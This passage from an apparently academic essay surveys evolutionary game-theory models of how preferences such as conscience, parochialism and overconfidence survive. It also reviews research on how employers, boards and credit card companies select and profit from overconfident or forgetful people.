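Cooperators have to be very demanding to survive. Suppose a woman who defects against someone who cooperates feels guilt as bad as losing g points. If g is 2, the guilt exactly cancels what she would gain by defecting. She is willing to cooperate with someone who is certain to cooperate, but she prefers to defect if there is any chance that he will defect, so no newcomer can get more than 3 points from her.

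If g is 3, she will cooperate with anyone who is at least 50% likely to cooperate. A newcomer who is known to defect half the time can average 4 against her, while she averages 1.5. He does better than her neighbours, who get 3 from each other, so people like him become more common. A stronger conscience makes her easier to exploit, much as devotion made the delegate easier to exploit in the ultimatum game.

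The demanding type survives only if people can always see one another's preferences. Suppose a woman of this type can't see her partner's preferences in one encounter out of a hundred. As long as everyone shares her character, she can be certain that he will cooperate. Once even a few defectors enter the population, she loses that certainty and defects whenever she can't see her partner's preferences. Cooperation is therefore unstable whenever visibility is imperfect. A woman with a little more guilt would cooperate despite the uncertainty, but then newcomers whose preferences she can see could exploit her in the other ninety-nine encounters.

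Mutual defection may also be unstable under partial visibility, since newcomers who recognise each other often enough can still gain by cooperating. Heifetz and colleagues note that Dekel and colleagues' model may have no stable outcome when people see some preferences but not others, because efficiency and self-interest conflict.

When preferences are completely hidden, self-interest prevails. Dekel and colleagues show that a stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs. They also show that every strict equilibrium, in which anyone who acted differently would do worse, is stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, someone who secretly defects among cooperators gets 5, and nobody treats him any differently. Conditional cooperators can't survive because they can't tell whom to cooperate with.

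Both equilibria of the stag hunt are strict, so when preferences are hidden, a population that hunts hares can keep doing so indefinitely. When preferences are visible, newcomers who hunt stags with each other (for a payoff of 2) and hares with everyone else (for a payoff of 1) displace people who always hunt hares.

Dekel and colleagues' results partly support Goetz, because selfish defectors do worse when others can see their preferences. But the types that replace them are not devoted to anyone. When partners meet at random, altruists whom others can exploit don't last, and neither do people who are only slightly too forgiving.

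### Letting people choose their partners

Goetz was concerned with people who choose one another, whereas Dekel and colleagues have them meet at random. In Frank's theory, honest people prosper by seeking each other out. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) allows any preferences, as Dekel and colleagues do, but lets any two people leave their current partners for each other if both would prefer it. Both must be willing to keep to the new arrangement without an enforceable contract.

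In one of their games, a pair does best if one partner takes on a burdensome role. That partner gets 2 and the other gets 8. If neither takes the role, each gets 3. By taking turns, they could average 5 each.

Selfish people can't keep to that agreement. Whoever is due to take the burdensome role would get 3 by refusing it, so both refuse and get 3. Changing partners doesn't help, because any selfish partner will do the same.

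Altruists, who care equally about both partners' payoffs, have the opposite problem. They are content as long as the pair gets 10 in total, so one may take on the burden every time without wanting to leave. Suppose altruists make up half the population, and the other half protect their own interests more carefully. If a fifth of the altruists end up with partners from the other group and always take the burdensome role, altruists average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4, while the other group averages 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6.

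Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preference that avoid both problems. They call the first "morally constrained selfish". Someone of this type values her own payoff only when the pair achieves the highest total it can, and otherwise values the outcome at zero. Two people of this type will take turns. If one gets stuck with the burdensome role, she can leave and find someone else of this type who will share it. People of this type therefore average at least 5, and since no pair can get more than 10 in total, no other type can average more than 5.

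The second type is "parochial efficient". These people care about the pair's total payoff when their partner is of their own type, and place no value on any outcome with anyone else. They pair up with each other and play efficiently. If one of them takes the burdensome role more often, the benefit still goes to someone of the same type, so the type's average payoff doesn't fall.

In an earlier version, Wang and Wu (2025) emphasised preferences that combine efficiency with a liking for one's own type. The later version shows that when types are visible, morally constrained selfish people do at least as well as any competitor, so a liking for one's own type is unnecessary.

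Altruists do better in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where the highest total payoff is 6 and both players get 3 when they reach it. Wang and Wu prove that people who care equally about both payoffs do at least as well as any other type whenever every efficient outcome splits the payoff equally, as it does here. When partners meet at random, these altruists cooperate with everyone, so defectors exploit them. When people can choose their partners, any two altruists paired with defectors leave them for each other, since they prefer a total of 6 to a total of 5. The defectors then end up paired with other defectors.

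Selfish people do at least as well as any other type if the highest total payoff is achievable in an equilibrium between selfish players, as it is in the stag hunt. Two selfish people hunting hares with their current partners can agree to leave and hunt a stag together, and neither will have a reason to break the agreement. Partner choice puts selfish people at a disadvantage only when the best outcome requires someone to pass up a gain.

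People with a moderate concern for others have no general advantage over either extreme. For any positive weight on the partner's payoff that is smaller than the weight on one's own, Wang and Wu can construct a game in which people with that weight get stuck in an inefficient outcome, just as selfish people do.

These results depend on the assumptions that anyone can look for a new partner without losing any payoff and that any two people who would gain by pairing up can find each other. Wang and Wu show only that the successful types earn at least as much as their competitors, so a rival type that earns just as much could survive alongside them.

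### When preferences are hidden

Wang and Wu also consider people who can't see one another's preferences directly. Everyone has a visible label, which may convey some information about what kind of person they are, and two people can try to rearrange their partnerships on that basis.

The two successful types now fare differently. A morally constrained selfish woman who wants to leave a bad partnership runs the risk that her new partner is only pretending to be like her. Such a partner could leave her with an outcome she values at nothing, so she may prefer to stay where she is, even though she would do better with someone of her own type. A parochial woman already gets nothing she values from other types, so the risk of meeting another one doesn't deter her. Parochial people therefore keep trying to pair up with each other, and Wang and Wu prove that this type still does at least as well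 as any competitor.

Parochialism is less attractive than honesty or kindness, and a chooser outside the group would have no reason to want it, because a parochial employee serves an employer of his own type well but cares nothing for any other. The model explains how parochial people could prosper by choosing each other, which is different from a boss choosing someone who is biased towards her.

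People can also end up with partners like themselves without choosing them, for example because relatives live near each other. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) studied hidden preferences in populations where this happens. The type that succeeds in their model, which they call *homo moralis*, maximises

(1 − κ) × her own payoff + κ × what she would get if her partner acted as she does.

The second part resembles Kant's idea that people should act as they could want everyone to act. Alger and Weibull found that evolution favours a κ equal to the degree of assortativity, which measures how much more often people meet their own type than they would by chance.

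The Prisoner's Dilemma helps explain why κ should equal σ. When her partner cooperates, *homo moralis* values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ, so she cooperates if κ is at least one half. If a few defectors enter a population of cooperators, and each meets another defector with probability σ, a defector earns σ + 5(1 − σ) = 5 − 4σ on average. This is less than the cooperators' 3 if σ is more than one half. If κ equals σ, *homo moralis* therefore cooperates in exactly those populations where cooperation earns at least as much as defection.

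Her moral concern therefore doesn't depend on anyone seeing it. It gives her an advantage because people who lack it tend to meet others who lack it. When σ is zero, people meet at random, so κ is also zero and she is purely selfish.

According to Wang and Wu, Avataneo (2026) allows preferences to depend on the other person's type, and finds that evolution favours treating everyone alike when people are unlikely to meet the same partner again, and partiality towards particular people when repeated meetings are likely.

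### Partial visibility and deception

Most real cases lie between full visibility and none. Critics such as Larry Samuelson have objected that models of preference evolution usually assume people can observe one another's preferences perfectly. Heifetz and colleagues responded by letting the two firms see each other's biases in only some encounters. With a at 1 and b at 0.5, the population then settles at the following levels of overconfidence.

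| Encounters in which the firms see each other's bias | Overconfidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.053 |
| 50% | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.005 |
| none | 0 |

When a bias such as a firm's overconfidence is only slightly visible to others, a small amount of it survives, and it disappears only when nobody can ever see it. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, becomes unstable as soon as visibility is imperfect, because a player has to either cooperate or defect, while a firm can be slightly overconfident.

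A selfish player would gain most by appearing to have a useful bias while continuing to maximise his own payoff. If anyone could do this without loss, observers would learn to ignore appearances, and appearing biased would bring no advantage. Heifetz and colleagues therefore assume that displaying a bias of m when one's real bias is τ reduces a player's payoff by c(τ − m)². They follow Frank in suggesting that someone who could suppress a blush might also react more slowly to danger, since blushing and reacting to danger both depend on automatic responses.

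| Cost of deception (c) | Real overconfidence | Displayed overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.053 |

As deception gets easier, the displayed bias hardly changes, but the real bias shrinks. An employer who judged applicants by appearance alone would see nearly the same thing in every row, even though the character behind it differed greatly. She needs to know how hard the appearance would be to fake.

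*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences: Darwin and Nash Meet Machiavelli* treats deception as something that evolves along with preferences. Suppose, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, that a selfish newcomer to a population of conditional cooperators can disguise his selfishness with probability p by giving up k points. He gets 5 when the disguise works and 1 when it doesn't, so after subtracting k he expects 5p + (1 − p) − k. This is more than the cooperators' 3 if 4p − k is greater than 2. If he gives up 1 point for a disguise that works 90% of the time, he comes out ahead, but if it works only 70% of the time, he would do better as an honest cooperator.

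Deceivers also do worse as they become more common. When two of them meet, both defect, and each gets 1 − k because the disguise lowers the payoff by k. If nearly everyone were a deceiver, an open defector would do better because he would not lose k.

Visible commitments can also come from outside a person's character. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) applies the indirect evolutionary approach to a population that includes conditional cooperators and can use what the paper calls moral AI. It concludes that moral AI creates selection pressure against the preferences that make it valuable. A device that guaranteed good behaviour might do this by making selfish people who use it trustworthy, as the mother made her loan safe by lending through a bank. Having a conscience would then no longer give anyone an advantage over them.

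### Who loses in these models

The resentful responder, the woman with a conscience, the parochial efficient type and *homo moralis* are all expected-utility maximisers, like the devoted workers in the hiring example. The material-payoff maximiser loses because of what he wants, so this literature doesn't show that evolution punishes rationality. The papers can give that impression because they sometimes use the word "rational" for people who maximise their material payoffs.

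Overconfidence looks like an exception. A firm that wants only money and overestimates what its products will earn is making a mistake by its own standards, and it makes more money as a result. But the mathematics doesn't distinguish this firm from one that judges its prospects correctly and enjoys being big, because both maximise profit plus τ times output and so behave identically.

An overconfident firm and a firm that likes being big would behave differently if they could learn. The overconfident firm would find that each unit earns 0.053 less than it expected, and if it were sensible it would correct its forecast and lose its advantage. The other would learn nothing that gave it a reason to change. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) extends the indirect approach to agents who learn from experience, sometimes with a mistaken model of the world. An agent whose model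 allows no revision is equivalent to one with particular preferences, but an agent with a more flexible model can adapt its beliefs, and so its behaviour. A firm that stayed overconfident by persistently misreading its accounts would be a real example of an irrational agent who did better because others could see how it decided.

Sven von Widekind extended Dekel and colleagues' approach to preferences that break the rules of expected utility theory. One example is rank-dependent utility, in which the weight a person gives to an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability. He found that stable outcomes still have to be efficient when preferences are visible. Preferences can therefore succeed whether or not they follow expected utility theory. Other people respond to what someone will do, and in these games either kind of preference can produce the same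 behaviour.

The models also differ from Goetz's argument in what they count as success. In the models, a type spreads only if it does well materially, so workers who give their employers everything become rarer, however many employers want them. If employers could manufacture copies of workers, as Goetz imagined powerful agents doing, the number of such workers would depend on how useful they were to employers, and they could spread without keeping anything for themselves.

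## Choosers who look for mistakes rather than goodwill

Most of the agents who have done better than the selfish maximiser so far did so because they wanted something different. But a chooser can also profit from someone who wants exactly what the selfish applicant wants and is mistaken about how to get it. Colin, who couldn't say no to a superior and didn't foresee this, was an example. Pointing out that rational agents can be altruistic doesn't defend rationality here, because the employer isn't looking for altruism.

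### A bonus that looks better than it is

An employer offers fixed pay plus a bonus of 100 for meeting a target. She knows that each applicant has a 0.4 chance of meeting it. Each could earn 100 elsewhere and cares only about his average pay. An accurate applicant values the bonus at 40, so he needs fixed pay of 60. An overconfident applicant thinks his chance is 0.6 and values the bonus at 60, so he accepts fixed pay of 40. Both would meet the target equally often, so the accurate applicant would cost her 100 on average and the overconfident one 80.

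She hires the overconfident applicant, who expects to earn 100 but averages 80. The accurate applicant she turned away earns 100 elsewhere, so being chosen has harmed the man she hired and left him worse off than the one she rejected. The devoted workers in the hiring example got something they valued in return for the money they gave up, but he gets nothing. It is also easier to show that he has made a mistake than it was with Nadia, the bookkeeper who stayed late for her boss, because he would turn the job down if someone convinced him of the true odds.

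He may still be an expected-utility maximiser, because he chooses correctly given his beliefs. He is irrational only if rationality also requires beliefs to fit the evidence, which most people would accept.

The accurate applicant comes out ahead only because he can go elsewhere. If there are enough overconfident people to fill every job of this kind, nobody may offer him more than 80. Santos-Pinto (2008), in *Positive Self-Image and Incentives in Organizations*, cites a survey in which 81% of a sample of clerical and technical workers at General Electric placed their own performance in the top 20%. If overconfidence is that common, an employer hardly needs to inspect anyone, because she can assume that applicants overrate themselves and will usually be right.

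### Betting against a worker

The example ignores risk. Most workers would rather have a steady wage than an uncertain one with the same average, so an employer who can see how hard they work would normally pay them a fixed amount. Santos-Pinto shows that the employer can do better if a worker is mistaken about his chances. She can add a side bet that pays him more after results whose likelihood he overestimates and less after results whose likelihood he underestimates.

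Suppose the worker would accept a fixed wage of 100, and again believes he has a 0.6 chance of success when the true chance is 0.4. The employer offers him 10 more if he succeeds and 15 less if he fails. The worker considers this a fair bet, since 0.6 × 10 = 0.4 × 15. In fact he loses 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 10 = 5 on average. He wants some compensation for the risk, but if his utility is the square root of his pay, about 0.4 is enough. Doubling the stakes doubles his average loss to 10 and roughly quadruples the compensation to 1.6. The employer therefore always gains by offering a small enough bet, but not by offering a very large one.

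The best contract for the employer pays 165 after a success and 33 after a failure. It costs her 86 on average instead of 100. Given the true odds, it is worth as much to the worker as a guaranteed wage of about 73. He loses nearly twice as much as she saves, because he also bears a risk that he wouldn't have taken if he had known the odds.

This also works if the worker underestimates himself. If he put his chance of success at 0.2, the employer could offer him more after a failure than after a success, and he would overvalue that contract too. Santos-Pinto (2026), in a correction to the paper, adds that she can bet against him only if he is wrong about what would happen at the level of effort she wants from him, not just about what would happen if he slacked.

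When she can't see his effort, his mistakes also affect how hard he works. Suppose effort costs the worker 10, and the true chance of success is 0.4 if he works and 0.2 if he doesn't. The table shows the bonus needed to make him work.

| Believed chance with effort | Believed chance without effort | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (true) | 0.2 (true) | 50 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 200 |
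| 0.35 | 0.05 | 33 |

The man in the third row thinks he will succeed whatever he does, so he sees little point in trying. The man in the last row underrates himself but overrates the value of effort, so a fairly small bonus will motivate him. Santos-Pinto's original paper implied that employing someone like him would never cost less than employing a worker with accurate beliefs, but the 2026 correction withdraws that claim.

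Overconfidence can also cost the employer money. If the worker in the first example thought he could earn 120 elsewhere, she would have to raise his fixed pay to 60, and he would average 100 after all. People who overrate their prospects at one firm may well overrate them at others. Overconfidence therefore saves the employer money only if it raises the value the worker puts on her offer by more than it raises what he thinks he could earn elsewhere.

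Workers can also misjudge each other. If two salespeople each underrate the other, their employer can pay each of them a little more when the other has a bad month and a little less when the other has a good one. Santos-Pinto shows that this lowers the employer's wage bill even if neither can affect the other's sales. In the earlier *Positive self-image in tournaments* (2003), he found that when a firm's workers compete for prizes, their overconfidence raises the firm's profits and lowers their welfare under a variety of circumstances.

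These are mathematical results, but according to *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022), a laboratory experiment by Sautmann (2013) supports the prediction that firms can exploit overconfident workers with contracts based on objective measures of performance.

### When the overconfident worker gains

In all these cases the employer keeps whatever she saves. In *Overconfidence and moral hazard*, de la Rosa (2011) considers employers who can't observe effort. A worker who overrates what his effort achieves will make the effort for a smaller bonus, which exposes him to less risk. But a worker who overrates his chance of success also likes contracts that pay a lot for success and little for failure, which expose him to more risk. When employers compete for workers, moderate overconfidence reduces the worker's risk on balance, and he benefits.

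In this example, a success brings the employer 200 and a failure brings nothing. The chance of success is 0.5 with effort and 0.3 without. The worker's utility is the square root of his pay, and effort lowers his utility by 1. Competition forces employers to pay out everything he produces, which averages 100 with effort. All three workers below know the chance of success without effort, but they disagree about the chance with effort.

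| Believed chance with effort | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Certain wage worth as much to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 148 | 52 | 94 |
| 0.55 | 139 | 61 | 96 |
| 0.8 | 188 | 12 | 74 |

All three work equally hard and average 100. The slightly overconfident worker does best because his pay varies least. The very overconfident worker is so sure of succeeding that he prefers the contract that pays almost nothing for failure, and his confidence reduces the value of his job by about a fifth.

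The accurate worker would like the contract in the middle row. He can't get it, because he would slack if he had it, and employers know this. He could promise to work hard, but like Parfit's hitchhiker, he couldn't make anyone believe him. He has the same aims as the man who does better, and loses out only because his beliefs about his situation are true. With these numbers, though, the loss is small, and he still has a job.

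De la Rosa thinks overconfidence could help explain why small bonuses sometimes work surprisingly well. In 1995, Continental Airlines got notable results by offering its hourly employees $65 each for every month the airline ranked in the industry's top five for punctuality. The economists who studied the case thought the bonus worked mainly because employees monitored one another.

The worker's gain disappears if one employer has all the bargaining power. In the 2007 working-paper version, de la Rosa finds that even slight overconfidence about the value of effort then hurts the worker, because the employer keeps the savings. He also finds that such an employer hires the most overconfident applicant if all are equally able. If they all have the same opinion of themselves, she hires the most able, who is also the least overconfident. Candidates who reach a final interview probably all think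 they are well suited to the job, so an employer who can judge their ability may choose the one with the most accurate opinion of himself.

### Overconfident managers

A company's owners may want a confident chief executive for a different reason. Much of a chief executive's income and reputation depends on one company, so he may turn down risky investments that shareholders want. In Goel and Thakor's model (*Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, 2008), some overconfidence makes a risk-averse chief executive more valuable to the firm. A board trying to maximise the firm's value is therefore more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one, even though the overconfident manager sometimes makes investments that destroy value.

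Promotion contests can favour overconfident managers even when the board doesn't intend them to. In a simple example, ten managers compete for one job, which goes to whoever earns the most this year. Nine choose a safe project that earns 10. The tenth chooses a risky project because he overrates it. It has a 20% chance of earning 30 and otherwise earns nothing. His project earns only 6 on average, but it gives him a 20% chance of promotion, while each of the others has less than 9%.

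Goel and Thakor find that a chief executive's confidence raises the firm's value only up to a point. Overconfident chief executives also spend too little on gathering information, and boards dismiss both the excessively overconfident and the excessively timid. Santos-Pinto (2022), in *Are Overconfident Workers More Likely to Win Bonuses or Be Promoted?*, models a contest between an overconfident worker and an unbiased rival who knows about the bias and reacts to it. Under certain conditions, a little overconfidence improves the worker's chances of promotion, but too much harms them.

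Humphery-Jenner, Lisic and colleagues (2016), in *Executive overconfidence and compensation structure*, found that boards give overconfident chief executives more of their pay in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed in advance. According to Lisic's (2015) summary of the research, they used pay data from 1992 to 2011. They couldn't observe beliefs directly, so they looked for chief executives who kept options they could already have used to buy shares far below the market price. Chief executives depend heavily on one company, so they would normally cash in such options to reduce their risk. Those who keep them presumably expect the price to rise further. Some may have had good reasons for optimism that outsiders didn't know about, but the results were similar when the researchers measured overconfidence from media coverage instead.

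The reason boards do this is less clear. One explanation is that they are exploiting overconfidence, since a very overconfident executive, much like the worker with the bonus, values options at more than they cost the firm. Gervais, Heaton and Odean (2011) supplied the theory behind this explanation in *Overconfidence, Compensation Contracts, and Capital Budgeting*. Another is that the options motivate the executive to pursue worthwhile projects. The two explanations predict different pay for overconfident executives with more bargaining power. Boards should give them their extra pay mostly as options if they are exploiting overconfidence, but mostly as cash if they are providing incentives.

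The published paper reports that bargaining power strengthens the link between overconfidence and options, and it favours the explanation that boards exploit overconfident executives. *Overconfidence and Incentive Compensation*, a 2014 draft by the same researchers, used data from nearly the same period (1994 to 2011) but found that bargaining power weakens the link, and it favoured the incentive explanation. Both versions find that overconfident executives get more options, and that result looks fairly solid, but the evidence that boards are exploiting them seems fragile.

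The answer also matters less to the executive than it might seem, because he can lose even if nobody set out to exploit him. The draft illustrates the incentive explanation with a project that has a 0.2 chance of success and pays the firm 6 if it succeeds. Managing it takes effort that the executive values at 1, and he counts risky pay at 70% of its average value. An accurate executive needs 1/(0.2 × 0.7) = 7.14 after a success, more than the project earns. An overconfident one who puts the chance at 0.4 needs only 3.57, so the firm can profitably hire him. He then gets an average of 0.71 for effort he values at 1.

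The draft also cites Otto, who found that optimistic chief executives receive smaller option grants and less total pay than their peers. This fits the idea that optimists accept worse terms, though Otto measured the amount of pay rather than the share that comes from options.

### Customers who pay late

Firms choose their customers as well as their staff, and some of the clearest evidence comes from credit cards. Suppose a customer can have a card with an annual fee of £30, or a free card with a £25 charge for each late payment. She takes the free card because she expects to pay late once a year, but she forgets four times and pays £100. A lender who could see how forgetful she is would be keen to have her as a customer.

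Ru and Schoar studied more than 1.3 million credit card offers in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?* (2020). Sumit Agarwal, who discussed an earlier version at a 2017 conference, describes the data as offers mailed to a representative set of American households between 1999 and 2011, along with information about those households. The researchers used software to read the letters, so they could record font sizes and pictures as well as interest rates and fees.

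Card companies sent less-educated people offers with lower introductory interest rates but higher charges for paying late or exceeding the credit limit. They also made these charges harder to notice by using small print or complicated language, or by where they placed the information. Cards that earned air miles went mainly to the most educated and relied much less on late fees and similar charges. Ru and Schoar conclude that card companies use rewards to sort customers whose types they can't see directly.

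Education is only a rough guide to whether someone makes mistakes. People with less education may also have less money to fall back on and pay late because they can't afford to pay on time. The study shows which offers people received but not whether they misunderstood them. Still, a lender worried only about customers running out of money would have little reason to hide its fees.

More recently, *Behavioral Cross-Selling* (Robinson, Russel and Shi, 2025) used data from a major American credit bureau to study credit cards that shops offer to their customers. These cards account for 17% of balances in the sample but 45% of missed minimum payments, which trigger late fees. A shortage of money can't fully explain the difference. At several large American retailers, direct revenue from credit card partnerships exceeds total operating income.

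Robinson and colleagues hypothesize that shops use their access to customers to sell them products that are profitable because people are inattentive or forgetful. A shop can do this without working out which customers are forgetful, by offering the card to everyone at the till and letting them choose whether to take it. Firms that hold detailed records could go further, and Ru and Schoar warn that the skills that help lenders design useful products also help them exploit people's biases. But targeting by education and selling cards at the till are much cruder than inspecting how a particular person decides.

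Better inspection could even help forgetful customers if lenders compete. Suppose half of a lender's customers pay £100 a year in late fees, the other half pay nothing, and each costs £20 to serve. If competing lenders can't tell them apart, they can afford to give every new customer a yearly reward of £30. Careful customers gain £30, and forgetful ones lose £70. If lenders could identify the forgetful customers, they would compete for them with rewards of up to £80, and those customers would lose only the £20 it costs to serve them. Careful customers would then have to pay the £20 cost of their own cards. A lender with no rivals would keep the £80 instead of offering it as a reward.

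### What the mistakes cost the chooser

A customer who overlooks late fees may also borrow more than she can repay, and the lender loses money if she defaults. Ru and Schoar found evidence that lenders take this into account. When American states made unemployment insurance more generous, which left people better able to pay their debts after losing a job, card companies relied more on hidden and delayed fees. They apparently want customers who make mistakes but can afford to pay for them.

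Employers have a similar problem. The overconfident worker with the bonus saves his employer 20 a year. But if his overconfidence also leads him to sign one bad contract every ten years, and each costs her 300, those contracts cost her an average of 30 a year and she would do better with the accurate applicant. Hiring an overconfident worker is safer for her in a job where his misjudgements affect little except his own pay.

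Her advantage may not last, either, since the worker can learn from his results. Suppose he starts out 90% sure that his chance of earning the bonus is 0.6, and allows a 10% chance that it is 0.4. Each failure multiplies the odds in favor of 0.4 by 1.5, and each success divides them by 1.5. If the true chance is 0.4 and he succeeds four times in ten, he will still be 80% sure of the higher figure after ten bonus decisions, but only 44% sure after 30 and about 14% sure after 50. A salesman with monthly targets could work out the truth in three or four years, but a chief executive with an annual bonus might retire before seeing enough results.

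The employer has no reason to speed this up and may prefer to give vague feedback. A firm that selects people for their devotion doesn't have this worry, because a devoted worker could learn exactly how much he loses by doing the job and still want to do it. The overconfident worker, if he learned the same, would ask for another 20 in fixed pay.
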